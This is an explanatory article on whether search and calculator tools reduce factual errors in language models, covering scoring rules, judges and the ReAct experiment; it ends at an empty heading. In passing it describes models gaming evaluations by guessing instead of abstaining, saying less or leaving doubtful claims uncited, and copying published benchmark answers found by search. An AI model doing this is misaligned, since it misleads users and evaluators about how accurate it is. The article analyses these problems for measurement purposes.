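# Whether tool use and action selection reduce factual errors in language model outputs

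## Answering from memory and answering with tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. It computes these probabilities using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted a very large body of text well. *Parametric knowledge* is the information a model can output from those weights alone. Researchers measure it with *closed-book* tests, which give the model no tools or documents.

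Most commercial assistants now use a model that can write a request to an outside program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code runner. This request is a *tool call*, and the program's output is added to the text from which the model continues. *Action selection* is the model's choice, at each step, of whether to answer or make a call, and of which tool to use and what input to give it. The hope is that a system that can look things up and calculate will state fewer falsehoods than one that can't. How much tools help depends partly on why models make errors when answering from memory, because a given tool can correct only some of those errors.

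### Why memory fails

The clearest failures involve facts that follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model can't work out a birthday from a person's name if the date was missing from its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already distinguished such arbitrary facts from those that follow from rules, such as sums.

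Kalai and colleagues put a floor under the errors on arbitrary facts. Their bound concerns base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through the later training that turns them into assistants. Let sr be the singleton rate, the share of the N training examples whose question turns up exactly once with an answer. Then, with probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

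Here $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question c. A birthday has 364 of them, so that term subtracts about half a percentage point. The next term shrinks as the training data grow, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This follows an old intuition from statistics that a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

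Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this, since most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They also point out that a program with a fixed table of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use, but it shows that the floor on errors results from a way of training and doesn't apply to every possible system.

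Strong models may now have trouble with rare facts mainly because they fail to recall them, rather than because the facts were missing from their training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model, given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, could either complete it or answer a question about the fact. It counted as recalled if the model could answer all four questions asked without the passage, two in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there?). Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of the full set when answering directly. Some of that gap comes from the stricter scoring for recall. Scoring alone less easily explains the difference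 between popular and obscure facts, which for Gemini-3-Pro was 5 points in storage and 21 points in the recall of stored facts.

Models built to reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed without that reasoning. This makes the effect of tools harder to judge, because systems often reason at greater length when they search, and part of the apparent gain from search may come from the extra reasoning.

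An answer from memory can also be right but incomplete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 closed-book questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The three strongest models failed to give any documented answer on only 2–3% of questions, but they gave both accounts only 50–52% of the time. Having two acceptable answers makes failure easier to avoid, so 2–3% is not an error rate for obscure facts in general. A search could at least show the model both accounts.

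A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it has no parametric knowledge of later events. The last months before the cutoff may also be well covered for some subjects and barely covered for others.

A model may also approximate facts that anyone could compute. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small open models multiplication problems with no room for working. Qwen3.5-2B correctly answered 66.6% of problems up to two digits by two digits and 26.5% of those with three digits by three digits. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader would hardly notice the wrong digits. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports the same weakness in multiplication more widely, especially in the middle digits.

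Larger models can work through a calculation in text, but doing so can take thousands of tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models of the time on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models were nearly perfect at addition. On multiplication and division, every model without extended reasoning made its first error, on average, no more than 60% of the way through the digits. The reasoning models did much better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation.

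### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a city announces that a new tram line will open on 1 March, and a model's training text includes dozens of articles with this date. In February, after the model finishes training, the city postpones the opening to 14 June. In April, somebody asks the model when the line opens.

From memory the likely answer is 1 March. The fact isn't rare and the model recalls it perfectly well, but it has stopped being true. With a search tool, things go like this:

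1. The surrounding software gives the model the question along with a description of the tools on offer. This text is the model's *context*, everything it can read while it writes.
2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a call: the name of the search tool and a query such as "tram line opening date".
3. The software recognises the call, pauses the model and runs the search.
4. The software adds the result to the context, say a news item on the postponement.
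5. The model resumes writing, now with "14 June" in front of it, and either answers or makes another call.

The search doesn't change the model's weights, so if someone asks the same question tomorrow without it, the model will probably answer 1 March. Even with the search, step 5 doesn't force the model to follow the news item. The result is added to the text the model predicts from, but the weights may still favour a different answer.

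The software can keep an *action log* of the calls made and the results returned. The model may also write a *reasoning trace*, which is text before or between its actions that explains why it is searching and what it concludes. Because the trace is the model's own account, separate tests are needed to establish whether it is faithful, meaning that it states the factors that actually determined the answer.

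### Who decides when to look something up

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, the model decides nothing about the lookup. For every question the software first searches a collection of documents and places the best matches in the context, and only then does the model begin to write. A common method turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, an embedding, and ranks the passages by how well their embeddings line up with the question's:

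$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{query}) \propto \exp(\text{embed}(\text{passage}) \cdot \text{embed}(\text{query}))$$

When a system retrieves passages for every question, the model can't make the mistake of failing to search, but it may receive irrelevant text on questions it could have answered from memory.

Another arrangement lets the model make one call if it assigns enough probability to starting one. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model this way. They had the model insert candidate calls into ordinary web text, ran all of them, and kept a call only if including it with its result made the next words easier to predict than including no call or the call without its result. Then they trained the model on the remaining examples. The filter tests predictability, which is only loosely related to truth. For example, a search for "Fast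 train success" returned a passage about a Canadian chart single and still improved the prediction.

The gains depended heavily on the tool. On T-REx, a test of completing statements with a missing fact, the model scored 53.5% with calls, mostly to a separate question-answering system, and 34.9% with calls disabled. On the trivia set TriviaQA, where it had to rely on a basic Wikipedia search, calls raised the score from 46.7% to 48.8%. Schick and colleagues blame the search engine's poor matches and the model's inability to rephrase a failed query. The limit of one call also prevented Toolformer from chaining tools. A question about who holds a post today, for example, may need the calendar first and then a search with that date.

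A loop removes that limit by letting the model choose its next action after each result, until it decides to answor reaches a cap. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the model used a browser in which it could search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, save a quotation as a reference, or stop and write the answer, with at most 100 actions per question in the evaluations. The model can recover from a bad first query this way, but every extra step is another decision that can go wrong.

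The loop came before the single optional call. In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. OpenAI then used human comparisons of answers to select the best ones, and evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) produced a similar loop in *ReAct* by showing a model a few worked examples that mixed written reasoning with Wikipedia searches. Toolformer, which used the single optional call, followed in February 2023. Microsoft put a GPT model into Bing the same year. Search has since become a normal part of commercial assistants, and users often can't tell whether an answer came from the model's weights or from a live search.

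### What a tool can mend and what it can break

A tool can supply a fact that the weights lack or that the model fails to recall, as with the tram line. It can calculate an exact answer where the model would approximate. The model can also use tools to check a draft by searching for its claims or running code on its figures, then correct any errors it finds.

Having a tool matters less than having one that suits the error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. A web search has no obvious use here, but one line of code would give the right answer. They add that search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because under ordinary grading a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by making up an answer.

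Each step of a tool call can also introduce errors. The model may not search when it should, or it may write a call that runs but answers the wrong question. In one of Toolformer's candidate examples, the text reported 85 patients (23%), and the model used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was correct but had no use in the text. Kreitner and colleagues make the general point that a calculator guarantees the arithmetic, but the model must still recognize that a calculation is needed and set it up correctly. A search may return nothing, or a page that is outdated or false. Even with a good page in its context, the model can misreport it. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining fabrications were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining what it had read. They also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, so a reader may be less likely to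 catch the remaining errors.

### False, unsupported, or no answer

The distinction between factual errors and unsupported claims rarely matters for closed-book answers, but it matters when a model cites sources. A *factual error* is a false claim presented as true. An *unsupported claim* is one that the evidence seen or cited does not support, whether or not it is true. Suppose the model answers "14 June" and cites an article that mentions a delay but gives no new date. The claim is true but unsupported. If it answers "1 March" and cites the city's original press release, the claim is false even though the cited page fully supports it. Checking citations against their sources would catch the unsupported claim but miss the factual error.

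*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one doesn't know. It avoids error but leaves the question unanswered. Partly for this reason, the definition of "hallucination rate" varies. One benchmark may count false claims and another unsupported ones, as a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted.

A tool can change how often a system abstains as well as how often it is right. Nakano and colleagues tested GPT-3 and WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. With one prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which the scoring counts as truthful but uninformative. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. It was more truthful overall, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative, but it gave false answers to some questions on which GPT-3 had abstained. For example, when asked whether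 a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something, GPT-3 had no comment, while WebGPT, which sometimes quoted from highly unreliable sites, answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

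## How a gain in factual accuracy is measured

Whether WebGPT's answers were better than GPT-3's abstentions depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Every scoring rule contains an assumption about this.

### Short answers

When a question has one short answer, such as a name or a date, a grader can compare the model's answer with a key. Suppose a model gets c questions right, i wrong and p partly right, and abstains on a. With n = c + i + p + a questions in total,

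$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{share wrong} = \frac{i}{n}, \qquad \text{share abstained} = \frac{a}{n}$$

A study of tool use needs to report how often a model answers correctly, how often it answers falsely, and how often it says "I don't know". If a search tool changed a tenth of a model's answers from false to "I don't know", accuracy would stay the same, even though users would read far fewer falsehoods.

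*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a closed-book test that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity. The model is prompted to answer only if it is confident, and a second model grades the answer. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is graded as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

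Jackson and colleagues report accuracy along with two other measures:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{n}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the answers are false. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the rate by the share not answered correctly:

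$$\frac{i}{n} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The index, now called the net score, runs from −100 to 100. On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is 69% of those it didn't get right. The lowest hallucination rate on the board, 4%, belongs to Gemini 4 Argon. A model with that rate and an accuracy of 48% would have the same net score as Fable 5.1:

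| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Hypothetical cautious model | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Over 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gives 200 more right answers than the cautious model and 200 more wrong ones. The net score treats this as an even trade because it subtracts one point for each wrong answer. With a penalty of k points instead, a guess that has probability q of being right raises the expected score only if

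$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Plain accuracy sets k at 0, so guessing can only raise a model's score, a flaw Kalai and colleagues criticized. With k = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Somebody checking drug doses might prefer k = 9, which raises the threshold to 90%. The cautious model would then score 30 and Fable 5.1 would score −130. The correct k depends on what people do with the answers, so no benchmark can determine it.

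A model that abstains on every question gets a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues admit that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they first tested. The top score is now 54, held by Gemini 4 Carbon.

The hallucination rate is useful for judging whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, but it is a poor measure of how many falsehoods a user will see. Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku on the original questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 63.6% and an accuracy of 65.4% for the much stronger Claude Fable 5. By the formula above, both models answered about 22% of all questions wrongly.

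A tool can reduce the number of wrong answers while raising the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Suppose that from memory a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. With search, it gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 5. Search halves the number of wrong answers, but the hallucination rate rises from 50% to 75% because abstentions fall even more sharply. The share of wrong answers among all questions is therefore a safer measure for comparing a model with and without a tool.

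### Long answers

There is no answer key for a long answer about a medical guideline, which may make thirty claims, two of them false. Marking the whole answer right or wrong would lose most of that information, so researchers usually split it into *atomic claims*, each stating one checkable fact, and check them separately. An early example, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that pass the check.

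In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks the claims in those answers by web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as a model that extracts the claims and writes a search query for each one, then uses the results to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

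SAFE reads only the snippets that the search service returns, never the pages themselves. If the evidence for a true claim is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may mark the claim as unsupported. An ambiguously worded snippet can also make a false claim look true. Fan and colleagues built their own judge mainly to fix this. (A judge here is a program, built around a language model, that grades another model's answers.)

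Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every request tells the tested model to cite sources in the text. Outside coding, the judge works like this:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a cited reference and some content attributed to it.
2. For each claim, a planner searches the web for up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough evidence. Each round returns five candidate sources, and the planner opens a few of them, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
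3. The program cuts the full texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so.
4. A model rules on the reference (does the source exist, with the details given?) and separately on the content (does the source back the claim?). If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

The claim counts as hallucinated if either ruling is against it. Fan and colleagues give an example about SimpleQA, a 2024 test made of short factual questions. A model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have passed the claim.

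The hallucination rate in HalluHard is

$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

H measures whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't back it. Without search, a model must also recall its citations from memory, so some of its failures will be true statements with bad references. Fan and colleagues report that search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but this doesn't show that factual errors halved.

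That average also mixes units. For coding, the judge flags a whole response if it contains any invented package, import or function call. Rates per response and rates per claim can differ widely. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, 64% of answers with 20 claims will contain at least one error.

### How far to trust the judge

To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label the claims in 10 responses to research questions, a little over 120 claims. This took about 10 hours because the students first had to understand the cited papers. The table shows how closely each automatic judge matched the labels the students settled on together, and how closely the students agreed with each other.

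| | On references | On content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The HalluHard judge did best on content, which is the harder ruling, but it led SAFE there by only about seven claims. With 120 independent claims, the margin of error on 87.9% would be about six percentage points either way, and claims from the same response aren't fully independent. Reading full texts should help, and the judge is probably better than SAFE, but ten responses on one kind of question are weak evidence of how much better.

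A judge's mistakes can also distort a comparison between two conditions. Say the judge passes a share m of the bad claims and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If m and f are the same with and without the tool, then

$$\text{measured gain} = (1 - m - f) \times \text{true gain}$$

If the judge misses 12% of bad claims and wrongly flags 12% of good ones, a real drop in bad claims from 60% to 30% would appear as a drop of about 23 points instead of 30.

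It is worse if the judge makes different mistakes on claims written after a search than on claims written from memory. Claims written after a search may come from pages the judge can easily find, while claims from memory may be just as true but harder to trace. Suppose 30% of claims are bad in both conditions, but the judge wrongly flags 20% of the good claims from memory and only 5% of the good claims from search. Search would then appear to cut hallucinations by about 10 percentage points even though it had no effect. The agreement figures don't rule this out, because Fan and colleagues don't break them down by whether the answer came from search.

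### Isolating the effect of a tool

Comparing a product that searches with a different model that doesn't can't show what search contributed. The test needs the same model and the same questions under these conditions:

- **No tool:** the model answers from memory.
- **Forced tool:** the model has to make a call before it answers.
- **Free choice:** the model can make a call or not.

Suppose accuracy is 60% with no tool, 72% with a forced search and 66% with free choice. The search results are useful, but the model doesn't look things up often enough. If free choice gave 78% instead, forced searching would be doing some harm, perhaps by putting misleading pages in front of a model that already knew the answer. A test without the forced condition can't separate a bad tool from a bad decision about using it. (Whether a call was needed and whether it helped are separate questions again.)

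It also helps to count question by question. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the tool, and d the number that it gets right only without it. The gain in accuracy is

$$\frac{b - d}{n}$$

A gain of 5 points on 1,000 questions could mean 50 answers fixed and none broken, or 150 fixed and 100 broken. In the second case the tool is adding many errors of its own, which the overall gain does not show, and the margin of error is about 3.1 points instead of 1.4. Some answers will change from right to wrong merely because a model's word choice is partly random. Running the no-tool condition twice estimates how many answers would change in each direction without the tool.

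Everything else should stay fixed, including the instructions about abstaining and the amount of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning alone can improve recall.

HalluHard runs some models with and without web search, which is close to this design, but it has no forced condition. Its conversations can also differ between the two conditions after the opening question, because the simulated user reads the conversation so far before asking the next one. The FACTS suite (Google DeepMind, 2025) is further from the design. It reports memory and search as separate benchmarks, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't give the effect of searching.

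### What can fake or hide a gain

A model can easily raise the precision of a long answer by saying less. An answer with four safe, supported claims has an error rate of 0%, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has an error rate of 10% but tells the reader far more. Fan and colleagues try to deal with this by judging five randomly chosen claims from each response. This stops long answers from dominating the total, but it doesn't remove the advantage of sticking to safe claims. The extraction step also excludes claims without a citation, so a model could lower its error rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

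The amount of checkable material varies. On the legal questions, the judge's extractor found 1,184 claims out of a maximum of 1,500 for Claude Opus 4.5 at low reasoning effort, and 1,454 at high effort. The hallucination rate hardly differed (46.2% and 44.8%). Reporting the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer would show this difference in volume, which the percentage leaves out.

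For short answers, a change in how often the model abstains causes the equivalent problem. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%, and the index didn't change. No tool was involved, but a search tool that encouraged a model to attempt more questions could produce the same pattern, and reporting only accuracy would hide the increase in wrong answers.

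A model with a search tool may also find the benchmark's answers, since many benchmarks publish them online with the questions. A model that copies from such a page hasn't shown that it can find and weigh evidence. Artificial Analysis guards against something similar in its run of the coding test FrontierCode, where an attempt scores zero if a scanner flags it for looking up the solution. For the new version of AA-Omniscience, the company dropped the 600 questions it had already published. It then released a new public set, and across 86 models the average score on public questions was within 0.2 points of the score on private ones. This suggests that the two sets are similarly difficult, but it is little evidence of how search would affect the scores, because the models had no tools and the comparison dates from the launch. A search test should block pages that contain the benchmark, or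 at least check the action log for them.

The judge may share the model's sources. In the tram line example, if the top search result is the city's outdated press release, the model reads it and answers "1 March", and a judge with the same search engine may read the same page and agree. An answer from memory that happened to contradict the page would fail. Both outcomes favour the searching model. Human labels, or sources chosen before the test, are the best protection, though they cost much more. A judge may also favour models from its own family. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini-thinking to grade several GPT-5 models, among others. In some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges from different companies to reduce this bias.

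A judge's ability to read sources can limit which systems are compared. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

Fang and Mackenzie (2026) also note in *FactSearch* that commercial search services may return different pages depending on the date, the location or the version of the service. If a team tests the no-tool condition in March and the search condition in June, nobody can repeat the search condition exactly. Their own checker sends queries through search software that users run themselves. On 50 question-and-answer pairs, it judged 91.1% of claims correctly with GPT-4, compared with 84.1% for FacTool, an earlier checker that relied on a commercial service. Fang and Mackenzie took the FacTool figure from its 2023 paper, so the difference may not come from the search engine alone. Their software still passes queries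 on to public engines such as Brave and DuckDuckGo, and they concede that results will vary as the web changes. Saving every page that the model and the judge received would at least let others recheck the verdicts.

Graders also change over time. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its combined index of model ability, and scores rose slightly. If a team had added a tool and changed the grader in the same month, part of the improvement would have come from the grader.

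Some tests have become too easy to show a gain. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's answer labels are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score around 97%. A better search tool could therefore add only about two points, and more than half of the remaining answers marked wrong could be mistakes in the key. On LongFact, GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% even without browsing, so a tool has little room to improve them.

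Harder questions leave more room for a tool to improve accuracy, so a test full of questions that models can't answer from memory will make search look more useful than it is for the questions people ordinarily ask. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models without tools to make sure the final set was difficult. Fan and colleagues based half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

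## The ReAct experiment: reasoning mixed with Wikipedia searches

Much of the early evidence that searching makes a model hallucinate less comes from a 2022 experiment by Yao and colleagues. They had one model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, answer the same questions in four ways: directly, by reasoning from memory, by searching without written reasoning, and by alternating reasoning with searches, which is ReAct. The model was weak by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers also read 200 of its attempts and classified what went wrong, which benchmark scores don't show.

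### A thought as a kind of action

Yao and colleagues start from the usual description of an agent. At step t, the model has a context made up of the observations o that it has received and the actions a that it has taken:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

It then picks its next action from a set A with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. For question answering, A contains a few search commands. ReAct enlarges this set to

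$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

where L is everything the model could write in ordinary language. An action from L is a *thought*. A search brings in text from outside, whereas a thought leaves the world as it was and brings back nothing. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. But the model chooses its next action from that context, so a thought can change what it searches for.

The language space L is practically unlimited, so a model starting from scratch would be very unlikely to learn which sentences help. Yao and colleagues relied on what PaLM had already learned about language. They left its weights unchanged and put a few worked examples in its context, six for one test and three for the other. People wrote these examples by hand, typing out their thoughts alongside their actions.

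The test with six examples was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The other was FEVER, in which the model must say whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. The model saw only the question or claim, and it had three actions:

- **search[entity]** returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if there is no such page.
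- **lookup[string]** returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser.
- **finish[answer]** ends the attempt.

This is a poor search tool, and deliberately so. Yao and colleagues wanted the model to find its way by reasoning.

One of the human-written HotpotQA examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) It goes like this:

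1. The thought sets out a plan: look up the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns an introduction that doesn't mention the eastern sector.
2. The thought notes the gap. A lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence saying that it extends into the High Plains.
3. The thought names the High Plains as the next thing to search for. That search returns a notice that the name can mean either of two regions.
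4. The thought picks the American region. A search for "High Plains (United States)" returns a passage with the elevation.
5. The thought draws the conclusion, and the attempt finishes with "1,800 to 7,000 ft".

The question doesn't mention the High Plains, so nothing prompts the model to search for them until it has the result of step 2. A system that searches only once, using the question as its query, may never retrieve information about them.

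Yao and colleagues created the other conditions by cutting parts out of the same examples. Removing the thoughts gives "act only". Removing the searches and their results gives *chain of thought*, in which the model reasons from memory. Removing everything but the question and answer gives the standard prompt.

### The scores

HotpotQA counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. All figures are percentages.

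| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then memory | **35.1** | 62.0 |
| Memory first, then ReAct | 34.2 | **64.6** |

On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. A single wrong detail can make a FEVER claim false, as in the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain of thought, the model wrote that the film was made in 2010. With ReAct, it searched for the film, found 2007 on its page, and rejected the claim. The act-only version made the same search but still accepted the claim, so having the page in its context wasn't enough to prevent the error.

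On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 2.0 points below chain of thought and 1.3 points below the standard prompt. This isn't clear evidence of a real loss. In a separate comparison on 500 random questions, ReAct with PaLM scored 29.4%, so changing the set of questions seems to move the score by as much as the gap between the methods.

The exact-match rule also counted some of ReAct's correct answers as wrong. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the test was made. ReAct found the new figure, which didn't match the outdated reference answer.

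In their announcement of November 2022, Yao and colleagues wrote that ReAct "systematically outperforms" methods that only reason or only act. ReAct beat acting alone on both tests, but their HotpotQA figures don't show that it beat reasoning alone. All of these prompted methods scored far below systems trained for the tests, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA after training on roughly 140,000 examples and 89.5% on FEVER after training on roughly 90,000.

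### Switching between memory and search

The best scores came from combining the two approaches, using one of two simple rules.

One method tries ReAct first. If the model hasn't finished within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, the software drops the attempt, samples 21 chains of thought and takes their most common answer. Stopping at these limits loses little, since only 0.84% of ReAct's correct HotpotQA attempts took seven steps.

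The software first has the model answer from memory by sampling n chains of thought. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, the software treats the model as unsure and runs ReAct.

These combinations are best compared with majority voting alone, because they also use voting. On HotpotQA, voting raised chain of thought from 29.4% to 33.4%, and adding ReAct gained only another 1.7 points. On FEVER, voting gained 4.1 points and adding ReAct gained another 4.2. The combinations needed only three to five samples to match the 21-sample vote.

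Neither rule checks whether an answer is true. If a ReAct attempt quickly finishes with a wrong answer, the model never falls back on memory. If a model has learned an outdated fact well, as with the tram line that was due to open on 1 March, its samples will mostly agree and the memory-first rule won't trigger a search.

### What kind of errors remained

To find out why the HotpotQA scores were so close, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts from each method, ReAct and chain of thought, and labelled them by hand. They attributed 56% of chain of thought's failures to hallucination, but none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up 16% of failures for chain of thought and 47% for ReAct, and 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Chain of thought also relied on invented facts or reasoning in 14% of its correct answers, compared with 6%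 for ReAct.

These are shares of the correct or the incorrect attempts, so they need weighting by accuracy before they say anything about all answers. If A is accuracy, $h_c$ the share of correct attempts with a hallucination, and $h_w$ the share of incorrect attempts that failed because of one, then

$$\text{share with hallucination} = A \cdot h_c + (1-A) \cdot h_w$$

For chain of thought this gives 0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56%, or about 44% of all answers. For ReAct it gives 0.274 × 6% + 0.726 × 0%, or about 2%. The same weighting for the other labels produces this estimate:

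| Share of all HotpotQA answers | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasoning and facts | 25% | 26% |
| Correct, with a hallucination | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong because of a hallucination | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong because of a reasoning error | 11% | 34% |
| Wrong because of a useless search | – | 17% |
| Right in substance, but no exact match | 20% | 21% |

Searching changed the kind of error much more than the number of errors. The model invented far fewer facts, but it reasoned badly about three times as often and sometimes could not recover from a failed search. In a typical chain-of-thought hallucination, the model confidently gave the wrong year for the first issue of a scientific journal. In a typical ReAct failure, the model was asked about an actress who appeared in *Hairspray* with nine named colleagues, and it set out to look up the colleagues one by one. ReAct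 also often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and searches. Yao and colleagues counted these loops as reasoning errors and suspected they might come from always picking the most probable next word.

These estimates are rough. With 50 attempts, the margin of error on the 56% is about 14 points either way, and finding no hallucinations in 50 failures is compatible with a true rate of around 6%. That rate would put ReAct's total at about 6% of all answers instead of 2%, still far below chain of thought. The reported 47%, 23% and 29% (for inexact matches) also can't come from exactly 50 attempts, because each attempt would count for 2% and every percentage would be even.

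The labels matter more than the sample size. Each failure got only one label, but when a model makes something up after a failed search, the failure could be labelled as either a hallucination or a search error. One of ReAct's correct answers shows how. Asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first, the model found a page about a district of Venice and no page for *About Time*. It then wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film and concluded, correctly, that *San Marco* came first. If the answer had been wrong, a labeller could reasonably have blamed the search.

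Another example suggests that the 0% is slightly too favorable to ReAct. Asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics, ReAct named the psychologist Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli". Yao and colleagues classified this as a correct answer that didn't match the reference, "Israel-American". But economists usually credit the game to Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, so ReAct seems to have named the wrong person.

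These results also don't show that ReAct gave users fewer false answers, because an answer based on bad reasoning is as false as one based on an invented fact. Some of ReAct's failures may have been loops that never reached an answer, but the labels don't separate these from wrong answers. On FEVER, the model could answer that it lacked information. Given the false claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, ReAct found nothing decisive and gave that answer, while chain of thought labeled the claim true.

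### The claim that the traces can be trusted

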